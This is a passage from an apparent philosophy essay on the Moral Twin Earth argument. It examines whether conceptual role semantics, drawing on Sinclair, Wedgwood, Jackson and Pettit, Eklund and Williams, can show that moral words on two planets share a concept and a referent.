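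The twin's sentence is in a foreign language, so the Earthling has to decide what it says before she can call it false. If she translates "R" as "right", she has already assumed that the words share a meaning. Dowell's objection to the judgement about meaning therefore also applies to the judgement that the sentence is false. The nearest experimental evidence doesn't help Horgan and Timmons either, since Khoo and Knobe's participants were much more willing to say that a human and an extraterrestrial disagreed than that one of them must be incorrect.

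A clear result would support the claim that the Earthling and the twin share a concept, but it would not show that "right" and "R" refer to the same property. Horgan and Timmons view moral judgements as commitments, and on that view the twin can contradict the Earthling even if their terms have no shared referent.

By itself, the judgement that we disagree with the twins supports much less. It is good evidence that we and they are answering the same practical question, about what to do or what there is most reason to do. If Plunkett and Sundell are right about basic words, answering the same question may require a shared concept of what one should do, and Elliott and Isserow's argument appears to need one too. But it doesn't require "right" and "R" to express the same concept, so a naturalist can keep the causal theory for moral words. She can't safely extend the theory to "ought", because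 none of these replies answers the story of Simon's move between planets, which doesn't rely on disagreement.

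## What a conceptual role is, and which role the twins share

Horgan and Timmons suggest that moral words mean the same on both planets because they guide action in the same way. This is close to conceptual role semantics, a general view in the philosophy of mind on which a concept has its content because of what it does in a person's thinking. If the view is true of moral concepts and the twins' concept does what ours does, we and the twins share a concept. But the view has many versions, and the twins' concept matches ours on only some of them.

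### What a role includes

Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, uses Gilbert Harman's statement of the view, which is that the contents of concepts and thoughts depend on "their functional role in a person's psychology". Ned Block describes this as a role in "thinking, problem solving, deliberation and the like", and more generally in linking what people perceive to what they do. Deliberation here can end in an intention or an action as well as a belief.

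A concept's role is the regular contribution it makes to the roles of the whole thoughts that contain it. Two concepts are the same if and only if swapping one for the other never changes a thought's role. To have a concept is to have mastered its role. This requires at least a general disposition to follow that role, though the disposition can sometimes fail.

The simplest example is "and", whose role consists of three rules:

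- From "P" and "Q", infer "P and Q".
- From "P and Q", infer "P".
- From "P and Q", infer "Q".

Anyone disposed to reason in this way with a word means "and" by it, whatever the word sounds like.

A conceptual role includes what people would do as well as what they have done. Suppose a girl has joined two sentences with the word "ul" only when she accepted both. Her record fits "and", but it also fits "or", because "P or Q" is true when both parts are. To find out which she means, we have to ask what she would do if she learned that P was false and Q was true. She would take back "P ul Q" if "ul" means "and", but could keep it if "ul" means "or".

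Some rules for moral concepts are much like these. If an act is wrong, it isn't permissible, and if it is obligatory, leaving it undone is wrong. These formal inferences connect moral concepts with one another, and people can accept them no matter which acts they think are wrong.

One argument for the view is that it explains how concepts with the same reference differ. Sinclair's example is "German Chancellor from 1933 to 1945" and "most evil individual of the 20th century". Both pick out the same man, but the first leads to thoughts of Germany, and the second to thoughts of moral reprehensibility and perhaps to certain emotions. Another argument is that having a concept seems to consist in being able to do things with it. Someone with no tendency to infer that a patch of grass is a plant doesn't have the concept of grass.

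The view also offers an explanation of Moore's open question. We can define a concept in the traditional way only if mastering its role amounts to knowing necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it. If the role of "good" includes a tie to motivation, a list of such conditions in non-moral words will leave that tie out, and people can still ask whether things that meet the conditions are good.

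### Three choices about roles

Sinclair distinguishes versions of the view by three choices, one of which is whether roles are narrow or wide. A narrow role includes only ties within the thinker's mind, such as the tie between believing that lying is wrong and intending not to lie. A wide role also includes ties to things outside the thinker. Boyd's theory gives moral concepts a wide role, since it matters to the concept of goodness that actual instances of goodness regulate how people use it. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) considers a different kind of role, in discussing naturalists who say that the properties C and D share a functional role because each satisfies human needs. That functional role is what the properties do in people's lives, whereas a conceptual role is what a concept does in their thinking.

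Sinclair assumes that any concept with a wide role also has a narrow one, which helps determine the wide one. The narrow role of "water", for instance, yields the description "whatever mostly causes my use of this concept in the actual world", and the thinker's surroundings determine whether that is H2O or XYZ.

Roles can also be normative or non-normative. On a non-normative version, the concept of wickedness has its content partly because people who judge an act wicked infer, or would infer, that whoever did it deserves blame. On a normative version, the judgement rationally commits them to this conclusion even if they never draw it. Sinclair doesn't choose between the two versions, but he mentions a possible problem with each. A normative version can't explain normativity in other terms, and a non-normative one may miss the sense in which mastering a concept means using it as one should.

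The remaining choice is whether a role is purely doxastic or conative. A purely doxastic role connects thoughts only with beliefs, while a conative role includes at least one tie to a motivating state such as a desire or a plan. Sinclair illustrates the difference with "wicked", which can mean either evil or great. On a conative account, the thought that torture is wicked gets its content partly from a tie to disapproval if "wicked" means evil, or to approval if it means great. On a purely doxastic account, the thought leads only to further beliefs, such as the belief that torturers are evil.

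The three choices give eight possible theories of a moral concept. Sinclair places Boyd's theory among those that take the role to be wide as well as narrow, non-normative, and purely doxastic. The expressivists Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard hold that the role is narrow, non-normative, and conative. Ralph Wedgwood's theory is like theirs, except that it takes the role to be normative.

### Why Sinclair keeps only narrow roles with motivational ties

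Sinclair rejects six of the eight. He rules out purely doxastic roles because moral judgements are practical. A rational person can hear that an act is unpleasant and say "So what?", but she can't be indifferent in the same way to its being wrong. Many philosophers conclude that anyone competent with a moral concept must have some motivation to act on it, although other motives can override that motivation. This view is called motivational internalism, and if it is true, an account that mentions only beliefs omits the motivation.

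Sinclair makes the argument conditional on internalism, which Boyd rejects, since he allows that someone could understand goodness and be indifferent to it. Moral Twin Earth can't settle this dispute, because Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the twins are normally motivated by what they call "right" and "good", so the case includes no indifferent population. One possible compromise is that a community needs the tie to motivation to have moral concepts at all, but an indifferent member can borrow the concepts from her neighbours, as Putnam borrowed "elm" from people who could recognize elms. This would give up Harman's idea that a concept's content depends on its role in a single person's psychology.

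Sinclair uses Moral Twin Earth itself to rule out wide roles for moral concepts, though he accepts that Putnam's story gives "water" a wide role. In the moral story, he and his twin are alike inside the head, but different properties cause their thoughts. They still seem to agree about whether one act is right and disagree about another. He argues that they must therefore share the concept of rightness, and that the best explanation is that what goes on inside their heads is the same. He concludes that, for moral concepts, "meaning just *is* in the head".

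Sinclair makes his moral twin an exact duplicate of himself "from the skin in", as Putnam did, but an exact duplicate would have the same moral beliefs, so the two couldn't disagree about whether an act is right. Horgan and Timmons avoid this problem because their twins aren't duplicates. Sinclair could let his twin differ from him too, but then the two would no longer share the whole narrow role. His argument would show at most that they share enough of it to have the same concept.

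The argument also excludes fewer wide roles than he says. If we and the twins share a concept even though C regulates our use of it and D regulates theirs, then neither C nor D can be part of what makes it that concept. But suppose a concept counts as moral only if harms and benefits to people have some influence on its use. That is a wide role, and both our concept and the twins' could have it, so the judgement that we disagree with them gives us no reason to reject this requirement.

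Finally, Sinclair assumes that the disagreement requires a shared concept. In a note, he objects that Plunkett and Sundell give no argument for treating this particular dispute as one over how to use a word. That may be a fair reply to them, but Elliott and Isserow explain the disagreement by beliefs about reasons, which need no shared moral concept either. Others, like Copp, say that similar concepts are enough. Sinclair replies that we and the twins disagree about the act's rightness itself. This reply relies again on the direct judgement about meaning, so Dowell's doubts about that judgement apply here too.

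So Sinclair's reasons for keeping only narrow, conative roles are weaker than he suggests, though the judgement about the twins fits such roles well. He then argues that such roles can't make a moral concept refer to a property, but even if he is right, two people could share a concept.

### Which parts of the role the twins share

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, divide ordinary moral thinking into three parts, which they call clauses. Input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral verdicts, internal role clauses connect moral matters with one another, and output clauses connect moral beliefs with what people do. The twins share only some of these with us.

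| Kind of clause | Example | Whether the twins share it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Killing is typically wrong. | Often, but not where C and D come apart |
| Internal role | If an act is wrong, it isn't permissible. | The formal inferences, but not all of the others |
| Output | People who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. | Yes, broadly, by stipulation |

Input clauses are first-order moral beliefs, or general tendencies to form them. Under ours, we infer "this killing is right" from "this killing would produce the most happiness", but under theirs, the twins don't infer "this killing is R" from the same belief.

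Even the internal role clauses differ in places. Jackson and Pettit's first example is that an agent ought to do whichever of her options is morally best. They expect people who find this too demanding to accept at least that the best option is always permissible. If "best" means having the best results, the twins would reject both claims, since they think that killing one person to save several is forbidden even when it has the best results. The twins do accept that a wrong act isn't permissible, because that inference is compatible with any view about which acts are wrong.

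The output clauses match only if we describe them fairly generally. If the concept's role included the exact strength of the guilt that follows a judgement, the twins' stronger guilt would give them a different concept, and an unusually anxious person on Earth would have a different concept too. The shared practical role has to be something like a tendency, of unspecified strength, to avoid, regret and blame what one judges wrong.

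Whether the twins' concept has the same role as ours depends on how much of the role we count. The whole role of "right" includes the first-order beliefs that lead people to apply it, and that role differs between the planets. If we put "R" in place of "right" in an Earthling's thoughts, she would draw different conclusions about the killing. But the practical role and the formal inferences are the same on both planets. So anyone who says that we and the twins share a concept because it has the same role must mean only part of the role.

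Even apart from Moral Twin Earth, there is good reason not to count a concept's whole role as determining its content. Holism, the view that every belief containing a concept helps to determine its content, implies that two neighbours who disagree about eating meat have different concepts of wrongness. It also implies that a woman who changes her mind about meat acquires a new concept and can't say that her old belief was false. Sinclair sets holism aside, but then we need a way to decide which inferences belong to the concept.

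Christopher Peacocke's notion of a primitively compelling inference is one candidate. A person finds such an inference compelling without deriving it from anything else, and doesn't think its correctness depends on anything further. The step from "wrong" to "not permissible" seems to qualify, but the step from "produces the most happiness" to "right" doesn't, since even its supporters argue for it. This notion gives the division Horgan and Timmons need in the case of the killing, but it doesn't exclude every first-order belief. Most people find the step from "he tormented the child for fun" to "he acted wrongly" as immediate as any formal inference, and would probably think an argument for it absurd.

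### Building a moral theory into the concept

Jackson and Pettit themselves count all three kinds of clause. Their view, moral functionalism, is a form of the analytic naturalism that Elliott and Isserow defend, and on it moral words get their meanings from their places in folk morality, the moral theory implicit in how ordinary people think. The method is the one Brink uses for moral properties, except that the result is supposed to give the meaning of the word. A toy theory with only two moral words shows how it works:

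*Killing is typically wrong, nothing wrong is permissible, and people tend to avoid what they believe is wrong.*

Replace "wrong" with the variable x₁ and "permissible" with x₂, and call the result T(x₁, x₂). It requires that killing typically has x₁, that nothing has both x₁ and x₂, and that people tend to avoid what they believe has x₁. Then:

*An act y is wrong if and only if there are properties x₁ and x₂ such that y has x₁ and T(x₁, x₂).*

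The definition contains no moral words after "if and only if". The real theory would be much longer, but the same method would define each of its moral words.

Horgan and Timmons attack this view in *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009). If the twins' folk morality differs from ours in its input clauses, applying the method to it yields definitions that pick out different properties than our definitions do, so the objection to Boyd applies here too. They add that on this view people with a different folk morality "would not possess the concepts of goodness, rightness, etc., at all". They call this chauvinistic because it builds the morality that humans supposedly share into moral concepts.

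The argument against moral functionalism is more informative about conceptual roles than the one against Boyd, which shows only that something other than causal regulation matters. Moral functionalism already makes meaning depend on a role, and that role includes both everything the twins share with us and the first-order beliefs they don't. If "right" and "R" mean the same, as readers judge, then their meaning can depend on the practical role but not on the beliefs that differ.

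Jackson and Pettit have two ways of dealing with moral disagreement among humans. The optimistic one is that people will eventually converge on a mature folk morality, which gives moral words their meanings. This doesn't help with the twins, whose best inquiry leads to Td. The pessimistic one is to admit that people with different theories mean slightly different things by moral words. The meanings would still be similar enough for many disputes to be substantive, but some would be merely verbal. Jackson and Pettit consider this a significant drawback and say that we may have to accept it.

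Jackson and Pettit also ask what could fix the meaning of moral words if the clauses don't. They consider people's intentions to mean what others mean, which can fail, and special non-natural properties, which they see no reason to believe in. In a note, they say that people can disagree about which substances are poisonous only if they agree on what it takes to be poisonous. But a consequentialist and a deontologist on Earth disagree about what it takes to be right. If the same standard applies to "right", the two already mean different things by it, and few people would believe that. The practical role that "right" plays for both of them is an obvious answer to Jackson and Pettit's question about what else could fix its meaning.

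Elliott and Isserow reply to the charge of chauvinism on the functionalist's behalf. They accept that a person fully understands a word only if she possesses the concept it expresses. But Horgan and Timmons also need a much stronger premise, that a person can possess a concept defined by a folk morality only if she belongs to a community with that morality. Elliott and Isserow see no reason for a functionalist to accept this. For them, possessing a concept is being able to distinguish the situations it applies to from those it doesn't, which doesn't require having a word for it. Many English speakers presumably had the concept of *schadenfreude* before they learned the German word.

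On this account, an Earthling understands "obligatory" by knowing how our folk morality relates it to other moral words and to the non-moral world. She can then describe theories that relate them differently, including the twins' theory, and so grasp the concepts those theories define. If she couldn't, she would also be unable to disagree with her own community's morality, because she couldn't consider any alternative.

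This answers the charge that functionalism cuts the two populations off from each other, but it doesn't give them a shared concept. Earthlings could learn what the twins mean by "R", and the twins could learn what we mean by "right", but each population would still use its own word for its own concept. The readers Horgan and Timmons have in mind judge that the words mean the same even before either population has studied the other.

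Elliott and Isserow's standard for having a concept also differs from Sinclair's. A twin who has studied our morality might be able to say correctly which acts we would call "right" but not be at all inclined to do them. By Elliott and Isserow's standard, she has our concept. On Sinclair's account, she knows a good deal about the concept but hasn't mastered it, since mastering a role means being disposed to follow it. If she does have our concept of rightness, it must be because she already had it under the name "R".

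### How much moral difference a shared concept survives

If the shared part of the role determines the concept, we should be able to change a community's first-order beliefs a great deal without changing its concept. Each of the following communities uses "right" and "wrong" to decide, intend, blame and advise, and accepts the formal inferences, but their first-order beliefs are progressively further from ours.

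1. People who agree with us about nearly everything but think it is wrong to eat meat.
2. The twins, who agree with us about most everyday acts but not about killing one person to save several.
3. People whose morality is built around preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity.
4. Rubin's twins, whose theory forbids helping others.
5. People who call an act "right" if and only if whoever does it is facing north. They feel guilty when they have acted facing south, blame others for it, and would die sooner than do it.

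Nobody doubts that the first community shares our concept. The third community comes from Golub's *Normative reference as a normative question*, which takes the example from an earlier paper by Williams. Golub has a strong intuition that we genuinely disagree with these people about what is wrong, and holds that communities can apply the same normative concept to very different natural properties. Golub calls this Conceptual Elasticity and explains it by saying that a normative concept's practical role makes it the concept it is.

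Sayre-McCord disagrees. In a passage Golub quotes, he says that if something other than what is right and good regulated a community's "right" and "good", we would have grounds for thinking that they didn't mean what we mean, even if the words guided their actions. We would still disagree with them, but in attitude, because we think they should care about what is good and they don't. Golub replies that if this is a disagreement in belief about what people should care about, it needs a shared "should", and the same moral kind is unlikely to regulate both communities' use of that word. If it is only a clash of attitudes, it doesn't do justice to the intuition. Golub admits having no argument that would persuade someone who lacks the intuition.

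Ordinary practice gives Golub some support. People on Earth have had moralities of honour. Historians say that duellists thought it wrong to refuse a challenge, and they use "wrong" here in its usual sense. But duellists also condemned theft and treachery, so their morality was closer to ours than that of Golub's community may be.

The north-facers are much harder to judge. They might have an absurd moral theory, or a compulsion that has nothing to do with morality. One source of the difficulty is that they don't meet a requirement Horgan and Timmons stipulate for their own twins, who use moral words to reason about what bears on people's well-being. This is a thin requirement on the content of the twins' morality, and it is neither a formal inference nor part of the practical role. Rubin's twins may not meet it either. So even if readers are right about the original twins, the case can't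 show that practical role and formal inferences are enough by themselves.

Elliott and Isserow's exercisers are meant to be people who clearly don't share our concept, but they differ from us in two ways. They apply "right" to exercise, and they don't seem to use it to blame one another or to override their other aims. We can remove one difference at a time. If they felt guilty about missing a session, shunned unfit people, and argued over whether one may skip a run to save a drowning child, it would seem fairly natural to say that they have a moral view, and a terrible one. A second community might apply "right" to exactly the acts we do, but only to file reports of them, and never decide, advise or blame on the basis of the files. Boyd could say that this community's word refers to what ours refers to, but it would be odd to call their judgements moral, or to accuse someone who mistakenly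 filed a murder as "right" of condoning it.

These cases suggest that practical role matters more to a moral concept than agreement about which acts are right. But the cases are open to Dowell's objection, since we are again judging what foreign words mean. The exercisers who worry about the drowning child also give some weight to other people's lives, which may be part of why their view looks like a moral one.

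The limit depends on what we count as part of the concept. If only the practical role and the formal inferences count, no first-order difference is too great, and the north-facers are making a moral mistake. If a moral concept must also have something to do with people's well-being, the north-facers aren't making moral judgements at all. Jackson and Pettit's more pessimistic reply has no sharp limit. On that reply, as the communities' input clauses differ more from ours, their meanings gradually become less like ours too, and more of our disputes with them are merely verbal.

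## Whether a shared role fixes a shared reference

Even if practical role makes the twins' "R" express our concept of rightness, we still don't know what either word refers to. Ralph Wedgwood has given the most detailed account of how a role could also determine reference. In *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001), he argues that a moral term's role in practical reasoning is enough both to distinguish its meaning from those of other terms and to determine "the property or relation (if any)" it stands for. He developed the view in *The Nature of Normativity* (2007). If he is right, the fact that C regulates our moral words and D regulates the twins' makes no difference to what the words refer to.

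### Wedgwood's rule

Wedgwood's main example in the 2001 paper is a comparison: x is, all things considered, a better thing for z to do at time t than y. We can write this as Better(x, y, z, t). Sinclair sets out the one basic rule that Wedgwood gives for the concept, which covers a thinker's own choices:

*Accepting Better(x, y, me, t) commits a thinker to a conditional intention to do x rather than y.*

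The intention is conditional because she intends to do x rather than y if she does either. Someone who thinks it better to walk to the station than to drive needn't intend to go there at all, but she intends to walk if she does either. Wedgwood also calls this preferring x to y, and "preference" is the handier word.

"Commits" means that if it is rational to accept the judgement, it is also rational to have the preference, at least once the question comes up. A man who judges that he had better stop drinking and then orders another beer has broken the rule, but he hasn't lost the concept, because having it takes only a general disposition to follow the rule. The disposition must also be non-derivative, which means it doesn't depend on an independent justification for following the rule. A wine drinker who always prefers the more expensive bottle because she thinks expensive wine tastes better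 has a derivative disposition. Her preferences follow her judgements about price only because of that belief, so they don't help to make "more expensive" the concept it is.

### From the rule to a referent

Wedgwood borrows the next step of his argument from Christopher Peacocke, who holds that a concept refers to whatever makes the thinking that defines it correct. Sinclair illustrates this with a concept F. People believe a thing is F when it is green, and infer from its being F that it is coloured. If F refers to the colour green, the beliefs are true and the inference never leads from a truth to a falsehood, whereas many of the beliefs would be false if F referred to squareness.

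The same method works for "and", whose role consists of the three rules given earlier. Two of them let us infer each part from "P and Q". For these inferences to preserve truth, "P and Q" has to be false whenever either part is false. The third rule lets us infer "P and Q" from its two parts, so "P and Q" has to be true when both are true. Together, the rules leave only one possible truth function. We need both kinds of rule, because the first two alone would also fit a connective that always produced a false sentence, and the third alone would also fit one that always produced a true sentence.

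Preferences aren't true or false, so Wedgwood uses a broader notion, correctness, which he thinks applies to beliefs and preferences alike. He then sets two conditions:

- The rule is valid if, necessarily, whenever the judgement is correct, the preference is the uniquely correct one.
- The rule is complete if the preference is correct only when the judgement is correct.

"Better" refers to the relation that makes its rule both valid and complete. This relation holds between x, y, an agent and a time if and only if it is correct for the agent to prefer doing x to doing y at that time, and a mistake to prefer doing y to doing x. The rule is invalid if the relation holds too often and incomplete if it holds too seldom. For example, the relation "x is better than y, and x is legal" would make the rule valid but incomplete, because it may be correct to prefer hiding a refugee even where that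 is a crime. Wedgwood concludes that "better" refers to the relation of being, all things considered, a better thing to do.

### The killing again

Suppose the twins have a word, "M", that guides their preferences as "better" guides ours. The Earthling judges that killing the one person is better than refraining, and the twin judges that refraining is "M" in comparison with killing. Wedgwood's account then applies as follows:

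1. On both planets, accepting the comparison commits the thinker to a matching preference, and this rule is basic to the word's use.
2. Each word refers to the relation that makes its rule valid and complete.
3. The rules are the same, so a relation that makes one of them valid and complete does the same for the other.
4. So "better" and "M" refer to the same relation.
5. The relation can't hold in both directions between killing and refraining, because then each preference would have to be the only correct one.
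6. So at least one of the two speakers is mistaken.

Causal regulation plays no part in fixing what "better" refers to. Suppose that the correct preference is to refrain. If "better" referred to producing more happiness, the Earthling's judgement would be true but would commit her to an incorrect preference, so the rule would not be valid. "Better" therefore doesn't refer to producing more happiness, even if everyone on Earth applies the word by estimating happiness. Earthlings just have a false theory about which acts are better. If the correct preference is to kill, the twins have the false theory, and if neither preference is uniquely correct, both speakers are wrong.

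The twins' temperament doesn't make both the Earthling and the twin right, because they are discussing the same agent. It could make refraining better for people with the twins' sense of guilt and worse for us, since Wedgwood's relation has a place for the agent and so can hold for one person and not for another.

### Eklund's thesis

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Eklund uses "Referential Normativity" for the thesis that concepts with the same normative role have the same reference. "Normative role" is his term for practical role. Wedgwood's account implies the thesis for any concept that his rule defines, but the thesis is more general. Someone could accept it while describing the role differently, for instance in terms of a tie to blame, or while denying that validity connects a role with a referent. The thesis also doesn't specify what the referent is.

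Eklund (2012) had already asked in *Alternative Normative Concepts* whether words with the same normative role as ours could apply to different things. He is concerned with the thinnest, all-things-considered use of such words, because a person can sensibly wonder whether she really ought to do what she morally ought to do. He counts Wedgwood's view among those that rule out this possibility, but notes that it still allows the words to stand for natural properties.

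If moral words can't share a conceptual role and differ in reference, several theories of those words are false. On Boyd's theory, causal links fix reference, but these links can differ while the role stays the same. On Jackson's theory, mature folk morality fixes reference. Eklund points out that this is trivial if "mature" means getting the moral facts right, and doesn't help if it means only that people have removed the incoherencies, since two communities could each do that and still differ. On Copp's view, calling an act "wrong" says that some justified standard prohibits it and also conveys an attitude. Eklund argues that this doesn't explain why the attitude should go with one property and not another, because "justified" is a normative word too.

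Eklund doesn't commit to Referential Normativity. Sinclair lists him as a tentative supporter of Wedgwood's approach, but Eklund's 2012 paper argues from both possibilities without deciding between them. According to Golub, the 2017 book raises a problem for realists from the apparent possibility of communities whose terms have the same normative role but different extensions.

### What makes a preference correct

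The comparison with "and" is weakest on the notion of correctness. A rule for "and" is valid if it preserves truth, and truth is not obviously a normative notion. But the natural view is that a preference for refraining is correct when refraining is the better thing to do. On that view, Wedgwood's account amounts to saying that "better" refers to the relation that holds when one thing is better than another.

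This needn't be a vicious circle. A theory of how a word refers may use that word, as when we explain "and" by saying that "P and Q" is true if P is true and Q is true. But we can also explain "and" by listing the cases, and nobody has an agreed list of correct preferences. So we can use Wedgwood's account to show that two words refer to the same relation, but not to say in other terms what that relation is. David Enoch, who follows Wedgwood in most respects, rejects his claim that having thoughts with a content is itself partly a normative matter. This removes one normative notion from the account but leaves "correct" in place.

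Boyd would consider this a serious problem. He says, in a 2003 paper that Golub quotes, that non-human linguists without anything like moral commitments should be able to work out what our word "good" refers to. Using Wedgwood's account, they could discover that humans and twins follow the same rule, and conclude that the two words refer to the same thing if they refer at all. But to say what that thing is, they would have to decide which preferences are correct. Boyd's own method looks for whatever best explains the practical achievements of moral talk. Golub doubts that it would leave the linguists any better off, because it is hard to identify those achievements without judging which goals are worth pursuing.

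A sceptic can also extend the thought experiment to "correct". Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, uses a regress of this kind against realists. Rationality may require us to intend what we know we ought to do, but something we can call rationality-twin requires us to intend what we know we ought-twin to do. If we apply the regress to Wedgwood, we get two semantic theorists. Our theorist concludes that both planets' words refer to whatever makes preferences correct, while the twins' theorist concludes that both refer to something different, namely whatever makes preferences correct-twin.

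Wedgwood can reply by applying his account again. If the twins use "correct-twin" to assess preferences just as we use "correct", the two words have the same role and so the same referent. This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that role determines reference.

Wedgwood needs only the claim that someone who judges killing to be better is rationally committed to preferring it. Clarke-Doane's point that learning what words refer to doesn't settle what to do is no objection to that claim.

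### From "better" to "wrong"

Wedgwood's rule governs an all-things-considered comparison, whereas the twins' "R" and "W" are supposed to be moral words. Merli's people, who decide everything by its beauty, can judge an act morally wrong and still prefer it, perhaps without being irrational. So even if Wedgwood is right about "better", Boyd could keep a causal theory for moral "wrong". The drawback, Eklund notes, is that there would be a fact about what one morally ought to do, but the theory wouldn't show that there is any fact about whether one ought, all things considered, to do it.

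Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, reports Wedgwood's first suggestion for bringing moral wrongness into the account, which is that judging an act morally wrong leads to judging that it is better, all things considered, not to do it. This can't be the whole role if the test of validity and completeness applies to it. Validity would require morality to outweigh everything else in every case. Completeness would make an act morally wrong whenever it would be better not to do it, so taking the slow road to work would be immoral. Wedgwood also considers versions in which moral judgements aren't overriding. These avoid the problem with validity, but the role still needs something to distinguish immoral acts from merely foolish ones.

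Blame is a plausible candidate, and Williams shows in detail how a tie to blame could fix a referent. He considers a concept, V, with two features. Judging that someone's act is V makes a thinker blame him for it, unless she thinks he has an excuse, and judging that it isn't V stops her from blaming him. Unlike Wedgwood, Williams holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which she responds best to her reasons in belief and action. As an example, he also assumes that Kantians are right that an act is wrong if and only if it violates the categorical imperative.

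Sally judges that Harry's cheating in an exam was V, and blames him. She judges that his tactical voting was not V, and doesn't blame him for that. Williams compares three things V might refer to:

- *Failing to maximize pleasure.* Sally would be blaming Harry directly for something that, on the Kantian assumption, isn't enough to deserve blame.
- *Being deceptive in pursuit of self-interest.* This might justify blaming Harry for cheating. But the absence of such deception would be a poor reason not to blame him for his vote, which could be wrong in some other way.
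- *Being wrong.* Both her blame and her restraint make sense.

So V refers to wrongness. This is true even if Sally is a convinced utilitarian who thinks wrongness consists in failing to maximize pleasure, because she then blames people on the basis of an inference that they acted wrongly. Her blame rules out referents that are too broad, as a preference does on Wedgwood's account, and her restraint rules out those that are too narrow.

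One might object that Sally's reason to blame Harry is his deceit, and that the wrongness of his act isn't a further reason. Williams replies that his argument doesn't need it to be one. Suppose Sally knows that Harry told tales either out of spite or to deceive, but not which. She should blame him even though she can't identify the reason, and the same is true if she knows only that he acted wrongly.

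For the twins, the argument gives the result that Horgan and Timmons say Boyd can't get, but it has limits. Williams describes another thinker, Suzy, who ties V to blame in the same way but also infers "this is V" directly from "this fails to maximize pleasure", and nothing could make her give up that inference. No single referent makes both habits reasonable, and he accepts that her concept doesn't determinately refer to wrongness. The twins seem more like Sally, because by stipulation they reached Td through careful moral inquiry.

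The argument also assumes that moral reasons apply to people whatever they care about. Williams says that if Boyd is right that moral reasons depend on human aims, the argument shows only that people who share the relevant aim refer to the same property. The twins' weaker sympathy might then affect what they refer to, if it left them without that aim.

Williams wants his thesis to cover people with a morality of honour, which raises a further difficulty. Suppose one of them judges that Theresa's kindness was V and blames her for it. Interpreting V as wrongness makes sense of his blame only if a person who thinks kindness wrong ought to blame people for being kind. Many readers would say that nobody should blame Theresa, whatever they think of kindness. Williams therefore has to defend a contestable claim about when blame is reasonable. His premises are generally contestable claims in first-order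 normative theory. They make his argument more informative than Wedgwood's about what "wrong" refers to, but anyone who rejects them can also reject its conclusion.

### Sinclair's objection

Sinclair accepts that moral concepts get their identity from ties to motivation inside the thinker's head, but argues that these ties can't make the concepts refer to robust properties. A robust property is one that our best account of what the world contains would have to include. He contrasts robust properties with properties in a minimal sense, which exist wherever there is a meaningful predicate.

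Schroeter and Schroeter object in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?* (2003) that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little," and Sinclair builds on their objection. Someone who grasps a concept that refers to a property should normally show some sensitivity to that property, as people who have the concept of green respond to green things. Wedgwood's rule requires no such sensitivity. A woman who tosses a coin to decide which of two acts is "better," and then always prefers that one, seems to follow the rule perfectly, but it would be strange to say that her word picks out a real relation between acts. Peacocke doesn't face this problem, since he allows a concept's role to include links with the world outside the thinker.

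Wedgwood's reply has two stages. He relies on independent arguments that moral concepts refer to properties, and then uses the rule to work out which properties those are. Sinclair responds with a dilemma:

1. Suppose the rule alone determines the referent. Then we have no reason to take the referent to be a robust property, because a person can master the rule without being sensitive to any such property.
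2. Suppose something else helps to determine it. If this is a causal link with the world, Wedgwood has given up his claim that roles inside the head are enough, and Moral Twin Earth counts against him. If it is something that has nothing to do with mastering the concept, then two concepts could have exactly the same rule although one referred to a robust property and the other didn't.

Sinclair thinks the comparison with "and" supports his side. Philosophers sometimes say that "and" refers to a truth function, but, as Hartry Field argued about negation, this is best understood as a roundabout description of the word's role, which adds nothing to the world. On Sinclair's similarly modest account of moral concepts, the thought that an act is right is true if and only if the act is right, and the concept contributes just the set of right acts. An expressivist can say all of this, and Sinclair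 concludes that conceptual role semantics supports noncognitivism about morality.

I think Wedgwood's best answer is to reject the way the dilemma divides the possibilities. On his account, a concept's referent depends on its rule together with the facts about which preferences are correct. These facts aren't part of what a thinker masters, but they don't vary from one concept to another, so two concepts with the same rule must have the same referent. Sinclair already accepts something similar for "water", whose referent depends on the local chemistry as well as on a role inside the head. If the facts about correct preferences, unlike the chemistry, are the same everywhere, Moral Twin Earth gives no reason to deny that they help determine reference.

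This answer also helps with the coin-tosser. According to the rule, the judgement is rational only if the preference is. A woman who had mastered the rule would therefore be under rational pressure to withdraw "killing is better" if she found that she had no good reason to prefer killing, however the coin landed. So mastery brings some sensitivity to reasons for preferring one act to another. Whether this amounts to sensitivity to a robust relation depends on whether there are robust facts about which preferences are correct.

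Sinclair is right that the rule can't establish that there are such facts, and Wedgwood's "(if any)" seems to allow for this. But Sinclair's argument doesn't show that people who follow the same rule might refer to different properties. On his own modest account, if "R" expresses our concept of rightness, the twins' word applies to the acts that are right, as ours does. He and Wedgwood disagree about whether the shared referent is a robust property of those acts.

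### A shared concept without a shared referent

The claim that a shared role is enough for a shared concept differs from the claim that it is enough for a shared referent. Golub notes that a causal theorist can accept the first and reject the second. But such a theorist then faces the charge of relativism that Horgan and Timmons made against Copp, and can't answer it by pointing to the shared concept.

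The second claim can also be true when people have different concepts, as with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". Williams's thesis concerns only what a concept with the blame role picks out, and he doesn't assume that a concept has its role essentially. So even if the twins' beliefs about killing differ enough from ours to give them a different concept of wrongness, their word and ours could still refer to the same property, because both are tied to blame in the same way. We can therefore ask whether the twins refer to what we refer to without first deciding how much of a role belongs to a concept.

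The evidence for the two claims also differs. Readers' judgements about the twins, if we trust them, support the first. To support the second, Wedgwood also needs facts about which preferences are correct, and Williams needs facts about when blame is reasonable.

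## Other explanations of shared reference, and the possibility that it fails

Wedgwood and Williams explain what a moral word refers to by its conceptual role. A realist can instead appeal to the properties themselves. Some properties may be so easy to refer to that our word and the twins' word refer to the same one, even though neither population applies its word perfectly.

### Why "water" shifts and "right" doesn't

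In 2016, Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson proposed an answer of this kind to Moral Twin Earth. They call a word semantically stable to the extent that speakers could use it differently, or in different surroundings, and still refer to the same thing. "Water" isn't very stable, since a change in the local chemistry would change its reference. If readers are correct about the twins, "right" is much more stable, because the twins' word refers to what ours does even though a different property regulates it and they reach different verdicts with it.

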